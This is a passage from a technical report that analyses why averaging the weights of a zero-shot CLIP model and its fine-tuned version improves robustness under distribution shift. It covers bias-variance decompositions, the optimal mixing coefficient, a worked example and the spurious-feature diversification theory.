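The decomposition applies to squared error, but the CLIP classifiers were trained on cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) and scored by accuracy. Reducing variance can lower accuracy. If the mean prediction for an image is wrong but 40% of runs get it right, a single run has a 40% chance of classifying that image correctly, while a large average will get it wrong. Averaging improves accuracy only if the mean prediction is right on enough images.

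Cross-entropy behaves much more like squared error. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) expands the cross-entropy of averaged logits for M independent members drawn from one distribution. The expected loss is the loss at the mean logits, plus a nonnegative term that shrinks as 1/M, plus smaller corrections. With two categories, the 1/M term is p(1−p)/(2M) times the variance of the gap between the two logits, where p is the probability that the mean logits give to one of the categories. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same scatter in the logits adds about 25 times as much loss on images where p is 0.5 as on images where it is 0.99.

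The wide-network assumption is easier to defend for fine-tuning than for training from scratch. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) notes that the linear approximation often fails at realistic widths, but holds well in fine-tuning because the weights tend to move so little. If the output were exactly linear in the weights, averaging the weights of networks with a common start would give the same result as averaging their outputs, however far apart the networks were. The locality term exists because real networks are not exactly linear in their weights.

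The source of the randomness is a more serious problem. In the kernel regime, the starting weights and the data determine which function the network reaches at the end of training. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) uses this to sample trained networks by sampling random starting weights. Ramé and colleagues, however, hold the starting weights fixed, as DiWA does, and apply the Gaussian-process variance to the remaining randomness, such as the order of the images, which should matter little in this regime. Differences in learning rate or training length can still make runs disagree, but the proof doesn't show that their disagreement follows the formula. It remains plausible that predictions scatter more on inputs unlike the training data, but the evidence has to come from measured disagreement between networks.

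The assumption that training samples interact weakly is also hard to reconcile with a useful classifier. ImageNet has over a thousand training photographs per category, and a network that learns about lemons from one photograph should change its predictions for others. If K were near zero between all the training photographs, it would also be near zero between them and new photographs of the same kind. Training would then reduce the variance almost nowhere, with or without a shift. Ramé and colleagues sketch a fix that groups similar training images into blocks and uses one image to represent each block. This would answer the objection, but they leave the details to future work.

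### Close weights and different mistakes

In the decomposition, the covariance term falls when the networks make different errors, and the locality term falls when their weights are close. But training choices that make the networks' errors differ also tend to push their weights apart. Ramé and colleagues measured this trade-off on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, testing on the art style with M = 20.

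| Same starting last layer? | Range of training settings | Weight average | Output ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| No | Narrow | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Yes | Wide | 56.6 | 64.3 |

Different starting layers made the ensemble better and the weight average worse. The learning rate could vary by a factor of about 30 in the wide range, against 5 in the narrow one, and some of the wide-range runs were bad. This lowered the ensemble's score by 1.8 points and the weight average's by 10.7, leaving the weight average below the 62.9% of an ordinary single run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a more extreme case, where averaging the weights of separately pretrained language models gave close to random benchmark scores.

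In practice, Ramé and colleagues require the networks to be linearly connectable but don't require Δ to be small. Networks are linearly connectable if the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights. This is usually the case when they start from the same pretrained weights and the same last layer, and are trained with hyperparameters from a narrow range.

Unlike the lemma, the weaker condition does not guarantee that the average will match the output ensemble, and it can be relied on only for the task on which it has been checked. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used the same kind of mixture as the CLIP ones, combining a pretrained vision-language model with a copy fine-tuned to predict which generated images people prefer. On the preference task, the curve behaved as linear connectivity would suggest, although the fine-tuned model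 was still the best point on it. On tests of visual understanding, even the weaker condition failed. Accuracy fell below the straight line between the endpoints, especially when the fine-tuned model's share was small.

### A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant

The cancellation itself carries over to the CLIP setting. Expand the outputs of θ0 and θ1 around the mixture (1−α)θ0 + αθ1. The zero-shot weights lie at −α(θ1−θ0) from the mixture and the fine-tuned weights at (1−α)(θ1−θ0). Weighting these deviations by the shares 1−α and α makes them cancel for every α, and the leading gap is

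output ensemble − weight average ≈ ½·α(1−α)·(second derivative of the output with respect to α).

The approximation requires the output to change nearly linearly or curve only gently as the weights move from one model to the other, but the two models need not come from the same training procedure. The factor α(1−α) is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.09 at α = 0.1, so the approximation is generally better near the endpoints.

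Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, extended the comparison to cross-entropy, again for two endpoints and any α. Their approximation is

loss of weight average − loss of output ensemble ≈ ½·α(1−α)·(V − C).

C is the second derivative of the weight average's loss along the path. V measures how unevenly the logits change from one endpoint to the other, as a variance over the categories weighted by the mixture's probabilities. The logits are also multiplied by a constant that calibrates the mixture, and this constant appears squared in V. V is never negative, so it always favours the output ensemble. It is small if the endpoints have similar logits or if the mixture is confident. If the loss curves upward along the path, C is positive and favours the weight average.

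They checked the formula on models fine-tuned with different learning rates, random seeds and kinds of image alteration. It correlated strongly with the true difference in loss once they left out the highest learning rate, which moved the weights too far for the approximation to apply. The formula matters for the ensemble account because a resemblance to output ensembles can't explain why weight averages sometimes beat them. Wortsman and colleagues combined fine-tuned versions of a very large image model, adding each one only if validation accuracy did not fall. On ImageNet, the resulting weight average scored 90.94% and the ensemble 90.93%. On the five shifted sets, the weight average scored 85.02% and the ensemble 84.33%.

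The rest of the DiWA theorem carries over less well because it assumes that all members are drawn from one distribution of training runs. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant are not, since the first learned from captions and the second also learned from ImageNet's labels. They therefore have no single mean prediction and no shared bias.

The variance term changes too. If only the fine-tuning is random, θ0 is a fixed set of weights with no variance. The covariance is then zero, and the equal mixture has a quarter of the fine-tuned model's variance, or 0.0225 if that variance is 0.09. If pretraining is also treated as random, both models vary, and their covariance is probably large because the fine-tuned model retains much of the pretrained one. The link to diversity shift also weakens. The distance between ImageNet photographs and sketches may determine the variance of the fine-tuned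 model, but it doesn't affect the variance of a model that never trained on ImageNet.

Ramé and colleagues faced a similar problem with methods that average checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during a single run. Later checkpoints have trained for longer, so the members aren't identically distributed. Their solution is to number the checkpoints in random order, which gives each position the same distribution and leaves the average unchanged. We could do the same here by tossing a coin to decide which model is member 1. Suppose the right answer is 1, the zero-shot model predicts 0.6 and the fine-tuned model predicts 1.2. The mean prediction is 0.9, so bias² is 0.01. Both models are 0.3 from the mean in opposite directions, so the variance is 0.09 and the covariance is −0.09. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.045 − 0.045 = 0.01, which is the squared error of predicting 0.9. The theorem now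 holds, but only as a roundabout way to compute the error of the average, so it has no predictive value.

### Other losses and unequal members

The original ensemble formula doesn't need identical members. *DICE* (2021) sets out its general form, in which the bias, variance and covariance are averages over the members. *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) derives a similar result for predictors that may differ from one another. The important change is that the formula averages the members' biases before squaring them. If two models have biases of +0.3 and −0.2, their equal mixture has a bias of 0.05 and a squared bias of 0.0025, far below the models' own 0.09 and 0.04. With biases of +0.3 and +0.1, the mixture's squared bias is 0.04, which is worse than the better model's 0.01. Averaging can therefore reduce bias, unlike in the identical-members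 case, but only if the models' systematic errors point in different directions.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this with a decomposition that covers cross-entropy as well as squared error. It defines disparity, which is zero if all the members have the same mean prediction and positive if their mean predictions differ enough. Disparity lowers the ensemble's bias below the members' average bias but adds to its variance. The two models in the CLIP experiments share an architecture, but their different training should give them different mean predictions and therefore some disparity. The guarantee is still only relative to the members' average bias, so the better endpoint may have less bias than the mixture.

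Another extension, *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023), goes beyond squared error to a family of scores for generated outputs, but it still assumes identically distributed predictions. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) allows models fine-tuned on different data with different settings. It derives an upper bound on the merged model's error, which can't establish that the merged model beats its endpoints.

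For any two models, the loss of an output ensemble is never above the straight line between the losses of its members, because squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the model's outputs. Together with the cancellation lemma, this gives the weak claim for the loss of a weight average, as long as the weights are close enough. The strong claim needs more than these two results. In Wortsman and colleagues' 2021 measurements, ALIGN comes closest to having equally accurate endpoints. On ImageNet-A, its zero-shot and fine-tuned versions scored 75.9% and 76.3%, and the equal mixture scored 81.0%. When the endpoints are further apart in accuracy, whether any mixture beats the better one depends on the size of each model's error and on how strongly their errors are correlated.

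## Theory: two unequal models and where the best mixture lies

A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant are one particular pair, so we can work out the error of their mixture directly, without averaging over all the training runs that could have happened. A model's error on an example is its prediction minus the right answer. Three averages over the test data are enough:

- E0 is the zero-shot model's average squared error.
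- E1 is the fine-tuned model's average squared error.
- C is the cross-error, the average product of the two models' errors on the same example.

Suppose the mixture's prediction is the weighted average of the two models' predictions. This is exact for an output ensemble, and the cancellation of first-order terms makes it roughly true for a weight average when the models are close. The mixture's error on an example is then (1−α) times the zero-shot model's error plus α times the fine-tuned model's. Squaring and averaging over the test data gives

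E(α) = (1−α)²·E0 + α²·E1 + 2α(1−α)·C.

This is a parabola in α. Its slope is zero at

α* = (E0 − C) / (E0 + E1 − 2C).

The denominator is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, so unless they always agree, it is positive and the parabola opens upward. Its lowest point lies strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if the cross-error C is below both E0 and E1. This is also the condition for the strong claim to hold under squared error.

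A mixture can beat both models even when the cross-error C is positive. If E0 and E1 are both 1 and C is 0.5, the equal mixture has an error of 0.75. The condition is stricter when the models have unequal errors. If E0 is 1 and E1 is 4, C must be below 1 for some mixture to beat both models, so the correlation C/√(E0·E1) must be below one half.

The idea comes from research on forecasting. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts, using each set's past errors to choose the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits them and Reid with the first general analytical model for combining forecasts optimally.

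The formula can also be read as shrinking the change made by one model that overshot, instead of as an ensemble of two models with different mistakes. Let d be the change that fine-tuning made to the prediction for an example. Then α* equals minus the average of (zero-shot error × d), divided by the average of d². It lies between 0 and 1 when fine-tuning moved the predictions in the right direction on average, but too far. The shrinkage and ensemble accounts give the same parabola, so finding the best mixture at α* is not evidence for one over the other.

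### A worked example

We constructed this example for this report. A linear model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 from two uncorrelated inputs. The true weights are (0, 0), so the right answer is always zero. The zero-shot model has weights (1, 0.5) and the fine-tuned model has weights (0, −1). The mean square of x1 is 1 in both the reference and shifted data. The mean square of x2 is 0.01 in the reference data and 1 in the shifted data.

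A model's average squared error is w1² + m·w2², where m is the second input's mean square. On shifted data, m = 1, so E0 = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and E1 = 0 + 1 = 1. The cross-error is C = 1×0 + 0.5×(−1) = −0.5, which is negative because the two models err in opposite directions on the second input. The best α is therefore (E0 − C)/(E0 + E1 − 2C) = 1.75/3.25 ≈ 0.54.

| | Reference data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
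| E0 (zero-shot) | 1.0025 | 1.25 |
| E1 (fine-tuned) | 0.01 | 1 |
| C (cross-error) | −0.005 | −0.5 |
| Best α | 0.985 | 0.54 |
| Error at the best α | 0.0098 | 0.31 |

Fine-tuning corrected the first weight but made the second one worse. The second mistake adds little error on the reference data because the second input hardly varies there. Under shift, the fine-tuned model's error grows a hundredfold, while the zero-shot model's grows by a quarter.

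Someone who chose α on reference data would pick 0.985 and get an error of 0.96 on shifted data. This mixture technically beats both endpoints, but it misses nearly all of the available gain. Conversely, α = 0.54 would raise the reference error from about 0.01 to 0.21. The CLIP models are easier to deal with, since many of their mixtures do well on both kinds of data. (The section on shrinkage follows gradient descent, the usual training method, through the same example.)

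An α close to the best value α* gives close to the minimum error, because the error exceeds its minimum by only (α − α*)² times the denominator. On shifted data, α = 0.5 gives an error of 0.3125, compared with a minimum of 0.3077. This may be one reason why 0.5 does so well for CLIP. Simple averages also do well in forecasting compared with theoretically better weights, which the economist Elliott describes as a long-documented puzzle that Bates and Granger had already noticed.

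Using one coefficient for the whole network also restricts the mixture. In the example, setting α to 1 for the first weight and 1/3 for the second recovers the true weights exactly. *NAN* (2025) derives the general version for two least-squares models trained on different tasks. To minimise the combined training error, the mixing coefficients must be matrices that depend on how much each task's inputs vary in each direction. The result doesn't give the best coefficients for a new distribution.

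### Why the peak moves under shift

Rearranging the formula for α* gives

α*/(1−α*) = (E0 − C)/(E1 − C).

A shift moves the peak toward the zero-shot model when it raises E1 − C by a larger factor than E0 − C. This usually happens after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model fitted the reference data, so its error there is low and has further to rise when the data change. The zero-shot model never trained on the reference data, so its error rises less. The peak can move this way even when the zero-shot model is worse under shift. In the worked example, the zero-shot model is worse on both kinds of data, and the best α still falls from 0.985 to 0.54.

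The best α should stay the same if the shift multiplies E0, E1 and C by the same factor. In the example, quadrupling the mean squares of both inputs does this, and the best α remains 0.985. The best α should also stay the same if the shift adds the same new error to both models. This happens when the right answers change in a way that neither model captures and that is unrelated to the models' existing errors. The average square of the change then adds equally to E0, E1 and C, and cancels in the formula. The whole error curve rises, but the gain over the better model stays the same.

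The formula also predicts that the peak will move as the amount of fine-tuning data increases, even without distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's last layer on 1 to 50 labelled images per category from seven datasets. With one image per category, the zero-shot model beat the fine-tuned one and small values of α worked best, but with more data the fine-tuned model was ahead and larger values worked better.

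They also mixed the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of EfficientNet-L2, an image classifier trained separately. On ImageNet-A, EfficientNet-L2 is more accurate than CLIP (84.7% against 77.6%), and of the three mixtures they list, the one with the largest EfficientNet share (0.75) did best, at 87.1%. On sketches, EfficientNet-L2 is much less accurate than CLIP (47.6% against 60.9%), and the mixture with the smallest EfficientNet share (0.4) did best, at 63.9%. On each of these shifted test sets, the best mixture was closer to the model with the lower error.

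### Comparing the formula with measured peaks

As a rough test, we can replace the squared errors with error rates (100% minus accuracy) and set C to zero, which gives α* = E0/(E0 + E1). The table shows the results for six models that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, using error rates averaged over the five shifted sets.

| Pretrained model | Zero-shot error rate | Fine-tuned error rate | Best α by the formula, C = 0 | Best α measured |
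|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | 15.9 | 23.7 | 0.40 | 0.10–0.20 |
| CLIP, large | 26.7 | 31.4 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, small | 41.9 | 46.2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| BASIC-M | 25.5 | 26.8 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ALIGN | 25.4 | 25.0 | 0.50 | 0.45–0.55 |
| Model pretrained on JFT | 34.7 | 30.2 | 0.53 | 0.60–0.70 |

The formula puts the six models in the right order, but the measured peaks are more spread out than it predicts. A positive cross-error would explain this, because subtracting the same C from both errors makes their ratio more unequal and moves the best α toward the better model. Matching the measured peaks requires a C between 77% and 89% of the better model's error, except for ALIGN, whose endpoints are too close to give an estimate. With error rates, C corresponds to the share of images that both models get wrong, so this explanation is a guess that the two models share most of their mistakes.

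The formula predicts the location of the peak better than its height. For the large CLIP model, the C that puts the peak at 0.35 implies a gain of 1.9 points over the zero-shot model, but the measured gain is 4.1. For the JFT model, the implied gain is 1.8 points and the measured gain is 2.7.

### When no mixture beats both

In one case, fine-tuning adds new errors that are unrelated to the old ones. C then equals E0 and the best α is 0, so giving the fine-tuned model any weight increases the error. In the opposite case, fine-tuning moves the model in the right direction but not far enough. If the fine-tuned weights in the worked example were (0.5, 0.25), the best α would be 2, and the error would fall all the way from α = 0 to α = 1.

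*OPDArena* (2026) tested language models beyond the fine-tuned endpoint by multiplying the weight change from fine-tuning by up to 2. Going past the endpoint often lowered accuracy on the training domain, and models trained on example answers also lost more of their other abilities. Moving back toward the base model kept much of the gain and recovered accuracy elsewhere, so fine-tuning had mostly moved these models far enough or too far.

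In Wortsman and colleagues' results, the best mixture also sometimes barely beats the better endpoint or merely matches it. On YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames, zero-shot CLIP scores 95.8% and the version with a fine-tuned last layer scores 66.5%. The best mixture scores 96.0%, and the equal mixture scores 89.7%. For the JFT model on ImageNet itself, the best mixture ties with the fine-tuned model at 85.4%.

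If the pretrained model is poor at the task, E0 is large and the best α is close to 1. *Losing the name before the box* gave one example, in object detectors. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) may give another. It studies reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. With one combination of model and training data, a mixture at α = 0.75 helped somewhat, but smaller values of α made results substantially worse on both the training domain and the new one. The other two combinations showed the same pattern more strongly. Weak pretrained performance would produce this pattern, but so would a failure of the averaged weights to behave like an ensemble.

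### A different α for each input

E0, E1 and C are averages over a test set, and their values can differ between kinds of input, in which case a single α is a compromise. *On Ensembling vs Merging* (2021) shows this for linear least-squares models trained on separate datasets, where the best weights for a new input are inversely proportional to each model's variance at that input.

Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, apply the same idea to CLIP. They assume the two models' errors are independent (C = 0) and derive the same formula, E0/(E0 + E1), for each image. To estimate it without test labels, they collect the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. The further a test image's features are from this collection, the lower the ratio of fine-tuned to zero-shot accuracy, so they give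 the fine-tuned model less weight there.

For a small CLIP model, this method scored 61.8% on the five shifted sets, against 60.6% for a weight average and 60.2% for an output ensemble with a fixed α. On ImageNet it scored 82.3%, against 82.5% for the weight average. The method has to run both networks on every image, which is a lot of extra compute for about a point of accuracy. The derivation also treats a ratio of errors as proportional to a ratio of accuracies. Error falls as accuracy rises, but not in proportion. Accuracies of 90% and 80% differ by a factor of 1.125, while the corresponding error rates differ by a factor of 2.

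*DaWin* (2024) computes a coefficient for each image from the ratio of the two models' cross-entropies. These coefficients varied across images and gave better accuracy than a single α chosen on reference data. Calculating cross-entropy requires the correct label, so this result measures what a perfect choice of coefficients could achieve. The paper then examines a substitute that needs no labels, the ratio of the models' entropies (how spread out their predicted probabilities are).

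### Where the formula stops applying

The formula is exact for squared error, but not for accuracy. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) notes that decomposing error with a covariance term is fairly straightforward for numerical predictions, but that no one had found a successful equivalent for right-or-wrong scoring. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) shows that averaging in a transformed space, which for cross-entropy means averaging logits, reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. Averaging probabilities can raise or lower bias, though it lowered bias in the paper's experiments.

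The accuracies of the two endpoints alone don't determine where the peak lies. Multiplying all of the fine-tuned model's logits by 1.5 leaves its predictions, and so its accuracy, unchanged, but gives it 1.5 times as much influence in an average of logits. A best α of 0.5 would then become 0.4. A difference in scale like this could explain why the CLIP models peak near 0.4 on sketches, where the two endpoints have similar accuracy.

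Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their ensemble of a small CLIP model and its fine-tuned version did best when α, the weight on the fine-tuned model, was 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 under shift. Both values are lower than the 0.63 and 0.47 that the formula gives with error rates and C = 0. Checking whether the fine-tuned model's outputs are too confident requires the calibration measurements.

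The other assumption, that outputs change almost linearly along the path, can fail even when the error stays low along it. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) trained networks on different wavelength bands of satellite images and interpolated between their weights. The error barriers along the paths were close to zero, but on test data containing both bands, the interpolated models lost up to 15% in average precision, a measure of classification quality. The drop was larger when the bands were further apart.

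The formula also takes C as given and doesn't explain why two related models should make different mistakes. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) offers a reason by counting the features each model has learned.

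## Theory: averaging spreads reliance over many unreliable features

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Yong Lin, Lu Tan and colleagues argue that the two models make different mistakes because they rely on different spurious features. A shift seldom breaks all of these features in the same direction. Averaging keeps the total reliance on spurious features about the same but spreads it over more of them, so more must fail at once to outweigh the invariant features.

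### Two wrong answers that average to a right one

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. The animal's shape is the invariant feature, but background and fur also identify the animal in the training photographs. Dogs are on the floor and have black fur, cows are on grass and have dotted fur, and camels are on sand and have brown fur. Suppose one model learns shape and background, and another learns shape and fur. Both classify every training photograph correctly.

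Then a test photograph shows a dog with brown fur standing on grass.

| Logits | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass makes the background model predict "cow", and the brown fur makes the fur model predict "camel". The averaged model gives the right answer. Averaging halves each misleading contribution but leaves the contribution of shape at 0.4, because both models use shape.

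Averaging two models' logits can give the right answer when both models are wrong, but only if their wrong answers differ. A dog with dotted fur on grass would push both models toward "cow", so their average would be wrong too. There must also be at least three categories, because with only two, both models would give the same wrong answer.

The same arithmetic would apply if the models disagreed for some other reason, such as random differences in training. Cases where averaging corrects two wrong models are therefore consistent with the feature account but don't prove that spurious features are responsible. (The section on measurements in trained networks counts such cases.)

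### The formal model

The general version has three equally common classes and any number of invariant and spurious features. Each feature is a vector that takes one of three values, one per class, plus a little random noise. For the feature "background", the values are floor, grass and sand. An invariant feature always has the value that belongs to the true class. A spurious feature does so in the training data, but under shift it keeps that value only with probability 1−p, where a larger p means a larger shift. With probability p, it takes one of the three values at random. It therefore matches the true class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and each wrong class with probability p/3.

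Lin and colleagues draw these outcomes once per class and feature, not once per image. If the draw puts dogs on grass, every dog in that test set is on grass. They define accuracy under shift as the average over all possible draws, so their results hold on average but may not hold for a particular shift.

A model has two parts. A mask, Φ, holds a 1 or a 0 for every feature, and the model adds up the vectors of the features marked 1. A linear classifier, w, then turns this sum into three logits. The model learns w from unlimited training data. If all feature values are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the logit for a class is simply the number of selected features that currently point to that class, apart from the noise. (Real training also divides by a constant, which doesn't affect which class wins.)

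### Counting the ways to fail

Their Proposition 1 covers two models that each use two invariant and three spurious features, with no feature in common. For an image of a dog, a model's two invariant features always add 2 to the logit for "dog", so a single model can fail only if none of its spurious features points to "dog". The ensemble sums the two models' logits, so its invariant features add 4 to the "dog" logit, and it has six spurious features. The table lists every combination that can lead to an error. Noise decides ties, so a tie leads to an error half the time.

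| Predictor | Where the spurious features point | Right class against top wrong class | Probability | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | All three to one wrong class | 2 : 3 | 2(p/3)³ | 1 |
| Single model | Two to one wrong class, one to the other | 2 : 2 | 6(p/3)³ | ½ |
| Ensemble | All six to one wrong class | 4 : 6 | 2(p/3)⁶ | 1 |
| Ensemble | Five to one wrong class, one to the other | 4 : 5 | 12(p/3)⁶ | 1 |
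| Ensemble | Five to one wrong class, one to the right class | 5 : 5 | 12(p/3)⁵(1 − 2p/3) | ½ |
| Ensemble | Four to one wrong class, two to the other | 4 : 4 | 30(p/3)⁶ | ½ |

The single model's error rate is 2(p/3)³ + 3(p/3)³ = 5p³/27, and the ensemble's is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729.

Proposition 1 gives the correct error rate for the ensemble, but it gives p³/9 for a single model, while the proof in the paper's appendix arrives at 5p³/27. The paper's simulations agree with the proof. With p = 0.9, the simulated accuracy was 86.6% for a single model and 97.4% for the ensemble. The proof's formulas predict 86.5% and 97.3%, while the proposition's p³/9 would put the single model at 91.9%. The ensemble is more accurate either way, but the correct gain is 10.8 points, not the 5.4 that the proposition implies.

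Most of this gain comes from cases where only one model is wrong. At p = 0.9, both models are wrong in 1.8% of cases, so correcting those cases can contribute at most 1.8 of the 10.8 points. The dog on the grass shows why averaging can work, but cases like it aren't the main source of the improvement in this small example.

### More features, and partners that are too weak

For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues replace the counting with a normal approximation. A model with n_v invariant and n_s spurious features has an accuracy under shift of about F(t), where

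t = (n_v + (1−p)·n_s) / √n_s

and F is a function that rises with t and whose shape depends on p. The numerator is the right class's expected lead over any given wrong class. Each invariant feature adds 1 to the lead, and each spurious feature adds (1 − 2p/3) − p/3 = 1−p on average. The denominator reflects the random variation in the lead, which grows with the square root of the number of spurious features because they fail independently.

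When two models have equal numbers of features and none in common, their ensemble has twice the expected lead of either model but only √2 times the standard deviation, so its t is √2 times as large. In the example with two invariant and three spurious features, t rises from 1.33 to 1.88 at p = 0.9. The approximation is rough for so few features, putting the single model's accuracy at about 91% when the exact value is 86.5%.

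Under the formula, learning more spurious features doesn't necessarily help a single model. If the model keeps its two invariant features but increases its spurious features from three to six, its t falls from 1.33 to 1.06. At p = 0.9, t keeps falling until the model has 20 spurious features, then starts to rise. The ensemble avoids this fall because the invariant features' contribution doubles along with the number of spurious features.

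Averaging can hurt if one model is much weaker. At p = 0.9, a model with 5 invariant and 20 spurious features has t = 1.57. Averaging it with a model that has 20 different spurious features and no invariant ones lowers t to 1.42. If the second model also has one invariant feature, the average has t = 1.58, slightly better than the strong model alone, even though the second model's own t is only 0.67.

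These figures are for an equal-weight average of the two models. Giving the partner without invariant features a share of 2/9 instead of 1/2 would raise t to 1.63. Its spurious features still point to the right class slightly more often than to either wrong one, so giving them a small weight helps. The formula for α* gives the same pattern.

Lin and colleagues also apply the model to a zero-shot network and its fine-tuned version. They give the zero-shot model 2 invariant and 4 spurious features and the fine-tuned model 1 invariant and 6 spurious ones, with no overlap and p = 0.9. The values of t are 1.20 for the zero-shot model, 0.65 for the fine-tuned one (the paper prints 0.97, which doesn't follow from its formula) and 1.26 for the average. Counting the combinations exactly gives accuracies of 84.3%, 65.0% and 87.7%, respectively. In this model, the average can therefore beat both endpoints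 even when they are 19 points apart. This could help explain the result on ImageNet-A, where the gain is large despite a wide gap between the endpoints.

### Why a weight average can differ from an output ensemble

In this setup, a weight average averages the masks and the classifiers separately, then multiplies the results. If only one of the two models uses a feature, its entry in the averaged mask and its share of the averaged classifier are both ½, so it contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ of a point. It contributes ½ a point in the output ensemble. A feature that both models use contributes a full point in either case. A shared feature therefore counts four times as much as an unshared one in the weight average and twice as much in the output ensemble.

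If the models share no features, weight averaging and output ensembling make the same predictions. If they do share features, the comparison depends on whether those features are invariant or spurious. Suppose the two models in Proposition 1 used the same two invariant features but different spurious ones. If each unshared feature counts as one point, the weight average would give the right class 8 points and a wrong class at most 6, so it would never fail. The output ensemble would give the right class 4 points and a wrong class up to 6, so its error rate would stay at 2.7%.

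Sharing spurious features has the opposite effect, because the weight average concentrates its reliance on them. When the models share one invariant and one spurious feature, the two effects nearly cancel. At p = 0.9, the weight average reaches 94.8% and the output ensemble 94.6%, both below the 97.3% they reach with no overlap. (The paper's proposition for this case attaches each formula to the wrong method, but its proof and simulations have them the right way round.)

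For the general case, let N_v and N_s be the two models' invariant and spurious features added together, counting shared ones twice. If o_v and o_s are the numbers of shared invariant and shared spurious features,

- output ensemble: t = (N_v + (1−p)·N_s) / √(N_s + 2·o_s)
- weight average: t = (N_v + 2·o_v + (1−p)·(N_s + 2·o_s)) / √(N_s + 14·o_s).

Lin and colleagues use these formulas to derive a threshold above which the weight average beats the output ensemble. For equal-sized models, the threshold is 3(1−p) shared invariant features per shared spurious feature. But this threshold doesn't follow from the formulas. For example, if p = 0.9 and two models each have 10 invariant and 20 spurious features, sharing one of each kind, the threshold is 0.3 and the actual ratio is 1. The weight average should therefore win, yet its t under the formulas is 3.57, below the output ensemble's 3.70. The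 models would have to share two invariant features for the weight average to win. The qualitative conclusion still holds, but the weight average needs more overlap in invariant features than the paper's threshold suggests.

The argument also requires models to share invariant features more often than spurious ones. Lin and colleagues conjecture that they do, because there are probably few invariant features and many spurious ones, so two models that each learn a subset are more likely to have invariant features in common than spurious ones.

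The conjecture that weight averaging beats output ensembling when the models' invariant features overlap was tested indirectly, by combining zero-shot CLIP with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. The weight average beat the output ensemble on the five shifted ImageNet sets, where both models should know the invariant features. It had no such advantage on collections of scenes, cars, textures and food, where fine-tuning on ImageNet should have taught few relevant invariant features. The result fits the conjecture, but the two groups of tests differ in many other ways, and nobody measured the overlap itself.

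The link to real networks is even weaker when the two models are CLIP and its fine-tuned version. Lin and colleagues expand a two-layer network around its pretrained weights, which splits the output into a fixed part, a part linear in the weight changes, and a part that multiplies the first layer's changes by the second layer's. Weight averages and output ensembles differ only in this product term, which Lin and colleagues compare to the mask multiplied by the classifier. The comparison suits two models fine-tuned separately from the same starting point. But the zero-shot model is the starting point, so its weight changes are all zero and share nothing with the fine-tuned model's. At α = 0.5, the weight average keeps a quarter of the product term and the output ensemble keeps half, regardless of which features are invariant. The four-to-two argument therefore doesn't carry over directly to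 this pair.

### What the assumptions leave out

The models in the theory learn separate sets of features, but a fine-tuned model starts with everything the zero-shot model learned. Suppose it keeps all six of the zero-shot model's features and adds three new spurious ones. The table compares this with the earlier case of no overlap, again with exact counting at p = 0.9.

| Accuracy under shift (%) | No shared features | Fine-tuned model keeps the old features and adds three spurious ones |
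|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 65.0 | 79.8 |
| Output ensemble | 87.7 | 84.6 |
| Weight average | 87.7 | 85.5 |

The gain over the zero-shot model falls from 3.4 points to 0.3 for the output ensemble and to 1.2 for the weight average. The gain is large only if fine-tuning replaces some of the old features or teaches the model new invariant ones.

Networks also don't pick their features at random. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, where the spurious feature is linear and the real signal is quadratic. It proves that the easier the spurious feature is, the more slowly the network learns the signal. Two networks trained on the same data will probably learn the same easy shortcut, and averaging can't dilute a shortcut that both use. Lin and colleagues saw this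 on coloured digits, where ensembling helped when there were many colour cues but not when there was only one (details are in the section on synthetic image data).

The same theoretical work makes the 0/1 mask seem more realistic, because in its experiments the network kept the spurious feature after learning the signal, and separate groups of units came to handle the two. But a mask gives every selected feature the same strength, so it can't represent a model that relies heavily on backgrounds and only slightly on fur. Differences in the overall scale of the two models' logits also matter, and Lin and colleagues treat them as a calibration problem.

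Every model scores close to 100% on reference data, because the models have unlimited training data and every feature is reliable in training. In the proof, reference accuracy doesn't depend on the number of features, although the paper describes the fine-tuned model as better there in its example because it has more features. The theory therefore can't explain why fine-tuning raises CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, or why averaging raises it further.

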